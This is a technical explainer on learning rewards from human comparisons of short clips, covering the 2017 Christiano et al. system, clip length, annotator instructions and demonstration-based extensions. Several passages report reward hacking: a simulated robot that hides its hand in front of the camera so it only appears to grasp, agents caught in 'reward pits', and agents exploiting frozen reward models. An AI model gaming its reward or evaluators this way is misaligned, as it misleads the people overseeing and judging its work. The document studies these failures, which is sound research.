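Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a more surprising label changes the reward model more. When the formula allows for random answers, a very surprising label has almost no effect, because it is more likely to be a random answer than a real preference. This protects the reward model from labeling mistakes but also makes it slow to correct predictions that are confident and wrong.

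Rahtz left this adjustment out of his reproduction because he couldn't see how to make it affect the gradients. The table shows that it does affect them, strongly at large gaps, but his agents reached his targets without it.

Someone who watches two clips can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The system leaves "can't tell" answers out of the data but keeps ties, for which the loss is smallest when the two sums are equal. In the example, a tie would push the predicted reward for every step of A down and for every step of B up by 0.178, which brings the sums closer together.

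Ties are common with the synthetic teacher in Atari because many pairs of clips contain no points. Christiano and colleagues found that ties never made up a large majority of the data, and say that ties still provide a good deal of information to the reward model as long as they aren't too common.

### Results on the robots

The synthetic teacher always chooses the clip with the higher total reward, so it makes no mistakes and fits the reward model's assumption that preferences depend on summed reward. As with Wilson's experiments, good results with such labels don't show that people choose in the same way.

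On the eight robotics tasks, the group compared training on 700 human labels with training on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 labels, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better.

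With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better *shaped*, meaning that it rewards steps on the way to success as well as success itself. This is plausible because each label pushes up the predicted reward for every step in the winning clip, so an action that usually comes just before a reward shares the credit. This imprecise assignment of credit may have helped here, although it is a weakness elsewhere.

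Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong. His reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although it had learned from synthetic labels based on the game's score, which changes only when a player misses. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the advantage might also come from the scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus, so the shaping explanation is unconfirmed.

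### Results on Atari

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks, and the group collected 5,500 human labels for each game. The paper lists synthetic label counts of 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots, but it then discusses results with 3,300 synthetic labels and ablations with 5,500, so the smaller numbers are probably a copying error.

With synthetic labels, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 labels. On Seaquest and Q*bert it eventually reached a similar level but learned more slowly. It never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Space Invaders and Breakout, although the agents improved a great deal and reached a score of 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

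Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why human labels sometimes did worse: people make mistakes, different contractors may judge the same run differently, and contractors work at an uneven pace, so many labels can cover a narrow range of situations.

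Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the failures more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work. They wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Q*bert and Breakout. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of Breakout, unless they meant the runs with human labels.

Each curve for human labels, on the robots and on Atari, shows a single run. The synthetic curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. The number of runs matters a lot because identical settings can succeed or fail by chance. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, his account of reproducing the system, Rahtz describes running three more copies of a job that had worked, in which an agent had to move a dot to the middle of a square. Only one of the three succeeded.

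The human runs also varied in ways unrelated to the algorithm. One author labelled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks because time was short, and the group attributes the uneven progress on Hopper to a contractor who didn't follow the usual schedule.

### Where people departed from the known reward

On three tasks, human labels led to a clearly different result from the game's or simulator's own reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right, human labels beat synthetic ones by a wide margin. The contractors had instructions to prioritize standing upright over speed. The simulator's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found this simple hand-written bonus less useful. The human labels therefore did better at least partly because they reflected a researcher's advice about the task.

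In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking cars. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anything, so neither a reward for overtaking nor synthetic labels based on that reward give it much to learn from. Human labelers gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. With their labels, the agent beat A3C, the algorithm from which A2C derives, and did about as well as DQN, an older method that learns the value of each action.

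These labellers were not adding up the game's rewards, since a clip in which the agent closes in on a car but doesn't pass it contains none. Their choices may still fit the summed-reward model, because the reward model can learn its own reward for closing in on cars, and the sum of that reward may predict the choices well. The Enduro labels contradict only the narrower idea that people act like the synthetic teacher.

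On Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing to judge. With only one run, they couldn't rule out bad luck or inconsistent labelling.

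### Behaviours that nobody had written a reward for

The group then taught the system three behaviours for which no reward existed, labelling the comparisons themselves. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, the Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

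OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the Hopper policy had about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person worked. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot managed the flip with that reward too, but they thought it looked much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. Because they were judging their own method by eye, this is more an illustration than a measurement.

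In the abstract on the conference website, Christiano and colleagues say the labellers saw about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, but in the paper itself they say less than 1%. The paper's figures support the second claim. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video out of 70 hours, or about 1%.

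The quality of the labels is limited by what the person can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the labellers judge depth.

### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it contributes. They used synthetic labels throughout, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

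Choosing pairs of clips at random worked better on some tasks than choosing them by disagreement. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs in his early experiments. He wondered whether asking about the most uncertain clips puts too much emphasis on strange situations at the expense of common ones.

Later results slightly favour choosing comparisons by disagreement. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses disagreement because it reliably gave the best policies among the methods that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that tests algorithms with simulated teachers who make various kinds of errors. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that disagreement beat random choice in every setting tried on one half-cheetah dataset. The advantage was smaller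 with 25 initial labels, probably because that was too few for the networks' disagreement to be informative, and with 100, probably because that was enough without careful selection.

*LEMUR* (2026) tested a related rule, which starts with a pool of pairs ten times as large as needed and picks those whose outcome is most uncertain. The rule gave a modest gain, and choosing pairs at random recovered most of the achievable return. The 2017 system's selection rule therefore looks like an optional refinement.

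The **no-ensemble** variant uses one network instead of three. It has no disagreement to measure, so it also chooses its questions at random, and the right comparison is with the random-question variant, which keeps three networks. Christiano and colleagues don't single out any effect of this change in their discussion. Rahtz used one network, a constant rate of labelling and simpler regularisation, and still trained agents to play Pong from synthetic labels and to stay level with other cars in Enduro from his own labels.

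Collecting all the labels at the start hurt performance much more. The reward model then learns only from the behaviour of an untrained agent, and has no labels for the situations the agent reaches as it improves. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Leike and colleagues explain this as *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The reward model may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, and the agent then learns to seek out those situations. Continued labeling can correct such errors, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during training and not only before it.

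In another variant, the synthetic teacher reported each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to match it by minimising the squared error. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks. Reward sizes vary greatly on those tasks, so a few clips with large totals can dominate the squared error, whereas a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, the group clipped the rewards and effectively predicted only their sign, which removes most of this problem. The two methods gave significantly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

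This ablation tested the comparisons but not the sum, because in both cases the predicted rewards in a clip have to add up to its score. The group also removed one form of regularisation and tried clips of a single step, which the next section discusses. No variant kept the clips but scored them by something other than a sum.

### What the authors flagged about the formula

Christiano and colleagues pointed out two choices in their formula. One, flagged in a footnote, was not to discount rewards within a clip. The agent did discount, by a factor of 0.99 per step in Atari and 0.995 for the robots, so the system weighted the same predicted rewards differently when fitting labels than when training the policy. Within a clip the difference is modest. At 0.99 per step, the last of 25 steps would count for 79% as much as the first.

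People may weight the steps of a clip much less evenly than that. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated teacher in *B-Pref* that gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 25-step clip, the first step would count only 8% as much as the last.

Also unlike Wilson's pairs, the clips being compared almost never started from the same state, and in such large tasks a state picked at random would usually be one that no agent could reach. Christiano and colleagues say that different starting points make human comparisons harder to interpret, but that their algorithm overcomes this difficulty even when the labellers don't understand how it works.

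The contractors' labels trained competent agents on most tasks despite this complication. But the agents' competence is weak evidence about how people choose between clips, because a reward model can mispredict many individual choices and still reward roughly the right behavior.

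## Why compare clips of one or two seconds, and what does the sum then mean?

The 2017 system needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each task, and people can give that many only if each one is quick. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed them clips of one or two seconds. As a result, the sum in the formula is only part of the return that the agent maximises over a whole episode.

### What a comparison cost

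Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average question, so each experiment with human labels needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. In a footnote to the longer version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labelling.

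Christiano and colleagues compared the human time their clips required with the time required for the Paris group's whole trajectories, but worded the comparison differently in the two versions of their paper. In the conference version, they estimate that whole trajectories would need about ten times as much human time per comparison. In the longer version, they say that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group in less than ten times as much human time. The second statement is about total time, which went up, but it is compatible with the first because it implies that each comparison took less than about a tenth as long. Both can only be rough estimates, since a program supplied the preferences in most of the Paris experiments.

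The gap would be much wider for long episodes. If a person compared two five-minute episodes by watching one after the other, each comparison would take ten minutes. At that rate, 5,500 comparisons would take about 917 hours and cost roughly $6,600 at the same wage, whereas the same number of clip comparisons took roughly 5 hours.

In practice, though, nobody would ask for 5,500 comparisons of whole episodes. The Paris group's APRIL needed only a couple of dozen rankings, and 24 comparisons of five-minute episodes take 4 hours, about as long as the clip comparisons. But in the ten minutes that one comparison of episodes takes, a person can compare about 170 pairs of clips. A couple of dozen answers were enough to fit a modest set of weights for a simple task, but a deep network that reads Atari screens needs far more. *SP3O* also argues that when each answer is a choice between two options,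 many short comparisons give more information than a few long ones of the same total length.

### The shortest clip worth showing

The clips lasted one or two seconds, rather than a tenth of a second, because Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Below that length, people needed a while to understand the situation however short the clip was. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame.

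The table shows why this rule is sensible. Its timings are invented for illustration and assume that a person needs as long as the two clips last to make sense of a pair, but never less than 3 seconds.

| Length of each clip | Time per comparison | Labels per hour | Behaviour judged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 60 minutes |
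| 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 600 | 60 minutes |
| 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 300 | 60 minutes |

Cutting the clips from 1.5 seconds to half a second saves no labelling time and shows the person two thirds less behaviour. Lengthening them to 3 seconds halves the number of labels per hour without letting the person judge any more behaviour in that time. Christiano and colleagues justify the clip length more briefly in the conference version, where they report that in early experiments, clips shorter than one or two seconds did not take significantly less time to label.

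On the robotics tasks, the group tried the shortest possible clip, a single frame, with synthetic labels. Performance was much worse, and they say that matching the results from longer clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Because the labels were synthetic, human difficulty in understanding a single frame can't explain this result. A 1.5-second robot clip contains 15 to 60 steps, so a label on a pair of clips adjusts 30 to 120 predicted rewards, while a label on a pair of single frames adjusts only two. The group did not run this test on Atari, where the reward model already takes four frames as input, but they found that longer clips were often easier to compare there because they gave more context.

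*SP3O* derives a related trade-off mathematically. The method trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments and assumes that people judge a clip by its discounted rewards plus their own guess at what its last action leads to. If a person watches N steps in total, in clips of L steps each, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν,

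where γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest error a person makes when guessing at the future. The square-root part grows with L because longer clips leave fewer of them to average over. The part with ν shrinks with L because the guess concerns a later moment, which counts for less. With γ = 0.99, going from one step to 25 makes the square-root part five times as large and the other part only 21% smaller. Longer clips are therefore worthwhile only when N is large or people guess badly.

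The *SP3O* experiments are consistent with this formula. On a simulated half-cheetah, with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six different budgets, the best clip length increased with the budget. However, a program supplied the preferences, and the budget counted steps watched rather than time spent judging. The experiments therefore don't account for the time people need to understand a scene, which determined the choice of clip length in 2017.

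Researchers still use clips of about this length. *S-EPOA* (2024) used 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, which the researchers labelled themselves, and *STAIR* (2025) used labelled clips of about one second in one experiment and two seconds in another.

These arguments concern how much a learner gains from an hour of labelling or a given amount of viewing. They don't show that people judge such short clips by adding up rewards.

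### From whole episodes to fragments

In the Paris group's maze, an expert ranked whole runs that all began in the same place. The 2017 contractors judged fragments of runs, and the two fragments in a pair almost never began in the same state. Using fragments and starting them in different states each leave something out of the sum.

Two clips can have the same summed reward even when the full episodes would not. In the thermostat clips from the background section, one room warms from 60 to 66 degrees and the other cools to 56. Both clips have a partial return of 0, because neither room reaches the rewarded band of 68 to 72 degrees. Suppose they are the first ten steps of two 100-step episodes, and that both thermostats work perfectly afterwards, warming their rooms at the speed seen in the first clip. The warmer room enters the band at step 14 and collects a return of 87. The colder one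 enters at step 30 and collects 71, so the episode returns differ by 16 points even though the clips tie.

Wilson and colleagues had used a shared starting state for their short runs. Without one, the sum is harder to interpret. In a third clip, the room starts at 72 degrees and cools to 68 with the heater off. The room stays in the band throughout, so the clip's partial return is 10, and the formula makes it the near-certain choice over the warming clip. But neither thermostat has made a mistake, and the scores differ only because the clips began at different temperatures.

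To account for a clip's beginning and end, let V(s) be the reward that an agent can still expect to collect from state s if it acts as well as possible. The clip's full effect on the return is then

S(clip) + V(last state) − V(first state).

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call this quantity the change in expected return. For the three thermostat clips it gives a different ranking from the sum:

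| Clip | Partial return | V(first state) | V(last state) | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on, 60 to 66 degrees | 0 | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Heater off, 60 to 56 degrees | 0 | 87 | 71 | −16 |
| Heater off, 72 to 68 degrees | 10 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

If two whole episodes begin in the same state, V(first state) is the same for both, and V(last state) is 0 because nothing follows. The difference between their full effects is therefore the difference between their returns, so the sum leaves nothing out. For two clips, the V(last state) terms don't cancel, and the V(first state) terms cancel only if both clips begin in the same state.

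*STAIR* treats one version of this as a problem in its own right, called stage misalignment. In one experiment, the researchers watched pairs of two-second clips and judged only whether both came from the same stage of the task.

These numbers use the thermostat's own reward, but a reward model can learn a different one. Suppose that it learned to predict, for each step,

r + V(next state) − V(current state),

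where r is the ground-truth reward. When these predictions are added up over a clip, every V in the middle cancels and the sum equals the full effect. Over a whole episode they add up to the return minus V(first state), and nothing the agent does can change V(first state). An agent that maximises these predictions would therefore also maximise the return. So the summed formula can fit people who judge a clip by where it leads, as long as the network can tell from its inputs how the state is changing.

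This helps explain how a formula that ignores the future could still train good agents. But it also means that the meaning of the learned reward depends on how people judged the clips. The model learns to reward the events in a clip if people counted only those, and to reward progress if they judged the agent's prospects. When labellers differ in this, their labels pull the same predictions towards different values.

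### What the annotator instructions asked for

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors written instructions that favoured counting events. For both the robots and Atari, they asked people to choose the clip in which "better things happen". The robot instructions add, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The Atari instructions contain nearly the same sentence and also say, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in", so it doesn't matter, for example, if one agent has more lives left or has reached a more advanced level.

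These two rules tell people to ignore the two terms that the sum leaves out. A person who judges only what happens in the clip ignores V(last state), and a person who ignores how the agent got there ignores V(first state). That leaves the value of the events inside the clip, which the summed-reward model assumes people are judging.

Some of the finer rules also fit a sum. For example, contractors could treat a clip as "purely average play" if the player's ship or character was already dead at the start, but a clip that showed the death was definitely bad. Like a per-step reward, this assigns the penalty to the moment of dying and not to every later frame.

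In the Reacher task, a robot arm should keep a green dot close to a red one, and staying at an intermediate distance is better than being near for a while and then far for a while. Suppose one arm is at distance 0 for half the clip and 2 for the other half, while another stays at 1. If the penalty at each step equals the distance, both average 1 and the clips tie. If it equals the square of the distance, the first arm averages 2 and the second averages 1, so the second scores higher. Summed rewards can therefore match this preference if the reward model learns a penalty that grows faster than the distance.

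Rules of priority fit a sum less well. For the one-legged Hopper, the main aim is to move right, and height matters only if the two robots are roughly tied on that. A sum can approximate this rule by giving movement a much larger weight than height, but a big enough difference in height will still outweigh a small difference in movement. The instructions for *S-EPOA* contain a similar rule for a walking robot, which should first stand upright and then, as a tie-breaker, move faster to the right.

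People didn't always judge clips in isolation. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. Playing also teaches people what usually happens next. The instructions for Enduro mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, so labellers who gave credit for closing in on a car probably expected a pass to follow.

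None of the 2017 ablations changed the instructions, so they can't show how much the wording mattered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested whether people can learn to answer as a formula assumes. Their volunteers learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short paths in pairs and chose one from each pair.

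In one experiment, 39 volunteers saw the partial return of each path next to it, although nobody told them to use it. The summed-reward model predicted their choices significantly better than those of 42 people who saw no numbers. In another experiment, ten people learned to calculate the partial return and practised choosing by it. Their choices then fit the model significantly better, and the effect carried over to a second game with different rewards. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some models in some settings.

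Instructions like those of 2017 can therefore plausibly bring people's answers closer to the sum, though a few written lines are probably less effective than training with practice. The study did not test whether people can ignore how the agent reached its starting point, as the 2017 method required, because both paths in a pair began in the same place. The volunteers also knew the exact rewards, whereas the 2017 contractors had only a short description of the task.

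Closer agreement with the formula didn't always produce better agents either. Reward models fitted to the choices of people who saw the partial returns led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted to the control group's choices, except with the largest training sets, where the two were equal. People who had trained to use partial return gave answers that fitted the model better, but the resulting policies were comparatively poor.

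### The constant that cancels

The sum also can't determine how high the rewards are overall. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any predicted choice between clips of equal length, as the worked example in the background section showed.

Knox and colleagues show the consequence with a task in which an agent must reach a goal and loses 1 point per step. Any ten-step clip from before the goal has a sum of −10. If the reward model instead predicts +1 per step, every such clip has a sum of +10. In both cases the formula gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. But the agent should hurry to the goal with −1 per step and stay away from it for as long as possible with +1, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent stops collecting rewards.

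This reversal depends on the episode ending when the agent reaches the goal. The table compares an agent that reaches the goal after 20 steps with one that takes 100. In the last two columns, every episode lasts 100 steps, so the faster agent waits at the goal for the remaining 80 steps. Waiting earns 0 per step under the original reward and 2 per step after adding 2 to the reward at every step.

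| Reward per step before the goal | Episode ends at the goal: 20 steps | Episode ends at the goal: 100 steps | Fixed length: arrives at step 20 | Fixed length: arrives at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | −100 | −20 | −100 |
| +1 | 20 | 100 | 180 | 100 |

Adding the constant gives the slow agent the higher total if the episode ends at the goal. With a fixed episode length, it raises both totals by 200, so the fast agent stays 80 points ahead.

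Comparing clips of unequal length could reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because adding 2 per step raises the sum of a five-step clip by 10 and the sum of a ten-step clip by 20. But this would work only if people compared short and long clips by their summed reward.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem because they had removed the endings that depended on the agent's behaviour. In Atari, the game still restarted, but the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. With their Atari discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the value of every state by 100, so the agent has no reason to change its actions.

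Christiano and colleagues, however, said they gave every task a fixed length because endings leak information about the task. They knew about the constant and mention it as a reason for normalising the predicted rewards. Knox and colleagues, citing the 2017 paper as an example, suggest that fixed lengths may be common partly because the sum performs poorly on tasks that can end early. That may be true in general, but the 2017 paper offers no direct evidence for it.

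Whatever the motive, removing the endings kept a serious weakness of the formula from appearing in the 2017 results. Knox and colleagues found that in grid worlds where episodes could end at different times, the summed-reward model performed extremely badly with both human and synthetic preferences unless they added a fix for the missing constant.

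## How was the summed-reward model combined with demonstrations?

In the 2017 system, people compared only clips of the agent's own behaviour, which was random at first. In games where a random player almost never scores, the early clips gave people no basis for a preference. Two lines of work between 2018 and 2019 used demonstrations to get around this, and both kept the summed formula. The first let an expert play first and then collected comparisons in the same way. The second ranked whole demonstrations and cut them into short pieces, so most of the labels described behaviour that nobody had judged directly.

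### Imitation first, then comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave two reasons for adding demonstrations. Random exploration covers too little of a game, and comparisons carry little information, a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Three of the group had worked on the 2017 system, and their training procedure extends it:

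1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes of the game.
2. The agent learns to copy the expert's actions.
3. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
4. The reward model trains on these labels. The agent then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached to them.
5. The agent plays 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, the annotator labels new pairs, fewer as time goes on, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far.

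The copying step comes from DQfD, an algorithm that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. DQfD trains a network Q to estimate how much discounted reward will follow each possible action in a state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Demonstrations are awkward data for such a network because they contain only the actions the expert chose. The estimates for all other actions could be anything, and the ordinary learning rule, which builds each estimate from the highest estimate at the next step, would spread the errors. DQfD therefore adds a loss

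max over actions a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action),

where m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and a positive margin for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, the expert jumped, and the network values jumping at 2 and walking left at 1.5. The loss is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and it falls to zero only when jumping leads by at least 1.

Hester and colleagues' agent learned from the game's real score. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the score with the reward model's predictions. Because the reward model kept changing, they recomputed its prediction each time the agent drew a stored step from memory. The demonstrations stayed in that memory permanently, and the margin loss applied to them throughout training.

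The reward model barely changed, keeping the summed formula, the 25-step clips and the allowance for random answers. The group dropped the ensemble and chose clip pairs at random, because choosing them by the ensemble's disagreement gave no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. They also left the agent's actions out of the reward model's input because they didn't help, so each predicted reward depended only on four frames of the screen.

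### What the demonstrations added

The group tested nine Atari games with 6,800 labels per game, and with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations took only 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. A synthetic teacher supplied most of the labels.

According to the abstract, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but in the detailed results they beat it in eight, all except Private Eye. In six games, they beat imitation even with the fewest labels.

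The demonstrations mattered most in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress, however many labels they had. In Hero, more labels didn't help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. On the other games the demonstrations made little difference, except in Enduro, where they hurt performance because the expert played poorly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

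The third column gives the scores of agents trained with the full set of synthetic labels plus the automatic labels described below. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of DQfD agents that received the game's real reward.

| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
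| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored less than a tenth as much as the expert, but the agent trained on the real reward didn't do much better, so the learned reward explains only a small part of the shortfall. It explains far more in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface the submarine for air. The synthetic teacher's penalty for the end of a game was small, and the agent more than made up for it by staying down and shooting. The teacher's comparisons also failed to convey how much more a player earns by rescuing divers than by shooting enemies.

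That second failure comes from the labels, because a synthetic teacher that always picks the clip with more points gives the same label to 10 points against 11 as to 10 against 100. The reward model can learn that 100 is much larger than 11 only if it is also trained on pairs that link the two scores.

In Enduro, the agent beat the expert even though the reward model fit worse than in any other game. Its loss stayed more than four times the lowest possible value. Points accumulate with the car's speed, so nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the network never learned to separate them. It did learn to recognise large events such as crashes.

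### Labels without an annotator

The demonstrations could also supply labels directly. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues paired each early agent clip with a random demonstration clip and recorded the demonstration as the winner. The first 500 comparisons contained 1,000 agent clips, so this added 1,000 labels without further human labeling, and two-thirds of the labels at that point in training were automatic.

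No one looked at these pairs of demonstration and agent clips. The labels depended only on which policy produced each clip, so a demonstration clip in which the expert stood still waiting for an enemy to pass was labeled as better than an agent clip that happened to collect points.

The automatic labels improved results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the games where exploration is hardest. In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons without these labels seriously damaged the agent's play. Ordinary comparisons in such games mostly end in ties, but automatic labels are never ties. The automatic labels probably also teach the reward model to value places that only the expert reaches, which would draw the agent towards them. They hurt results in Breakout, where the experts never used the best strategy of tunnelling through the wall and letting the ball bounce behind it.

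### Human annotators and reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no background in reinforcement learning and told them, as in 2017, to judge only what they could see in the clip. Compared with agents trained on synthetic labels, agents trained on human labels did better in Beamrider, about as well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

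Careless answers explain part of the gap. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and when the group added errors at those rates to synthetic labels, performance dropped substantially only in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger cause was that annotators judged play by something other than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

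The group had expected people to have an advantage in the hard exploration games, since a person can reward a promising direction before the agent scores any points. The annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but the agent didn't explore more. It fell into "reward pits", where it could repeat the same fruitless behaviour and keep collecting predicted reward.

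Such a trap can arise even when the annotator's preference is sensible. Suppose the annotator prefers clips in which the character walks towards a key, and the reward model learns to give 1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. An agent that takes two steps forward and two back gets a reward of 2 on every round trip and never needs to pick up the key. The progress reward from the previous section avoids this problem because it adds the value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, so a round trip adds up to zero. Summing the learned rewards can turn a sensible preference into a bad reward if the model doesn't learn from the labels to penalize steps back as much as it rewards steps forward.

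### Reusing a finished reward model

To test whether the learned rewards worked on their own, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original, even though a reward model already trained on every label should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward went up while their score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward model. During normal training, an annotator sees such an exploit in the next batch of clips and labels it as bad.

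McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, followed this up with a simulated half-cheetah. They varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More practice made the original agent better but made new agents trained on its finished reward model worse. They suspect that the well-practised agent filled the data with good running, so the reward model had little data on the mistakes new agents make. In a small two-room environment, averaging five networks removed the failures without changing how well the original agent did.

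The labels in these experiments came from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true summed reward, so the assumed model of choice was exactly right. The failures must therefore have come from what the comparisons covered and how the network generalised. Even when the formula is correct, an agent's success is poor evidence that its reward model is correct.

Such failures can sometimes be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a method for correcting flawed reward functions, and new agents trained on the corrected versions performed close to optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when a new agent trained for many more steps than the method had used during the repair.

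### Ranking whole demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They wanted an agent to outperform its demonstrators without anyone supervising its training. Imitation can't easily do this, because it copies the demonstrators' mistakes. T-REX instead learns a reward model that explains a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best, then trains a new agent on the finished model. It trains the reward model with the same loss as the 2017 system, applied to the summed predicted rewards of the two demonstrations in each pair. The reward depends on states alone, so the demonstrations can be videos with no record of the actions.

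A dozen demonstrations give only 66 pairs of trajectories, far too few to train a deep network. T-REX therefore cuts random snippets of equal length from the two trajectories in a pair and labels each pair of snippets the same way as the trajectories they came from. For simulated robots, T-REX used 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets from 1,000-step runs. For most Atari games, it used 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long.

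The T-REX demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by true score. The T-REX agent beat the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score on four. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. It scored nothing in Hero, where the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues had also failed. The simulated half-cheetah and hopper beat their best demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality, while the four-legged ant did much worse than its better set of demonstrations. Each Atari figure is the best of three training runs, so it overstates the method's typical performance.

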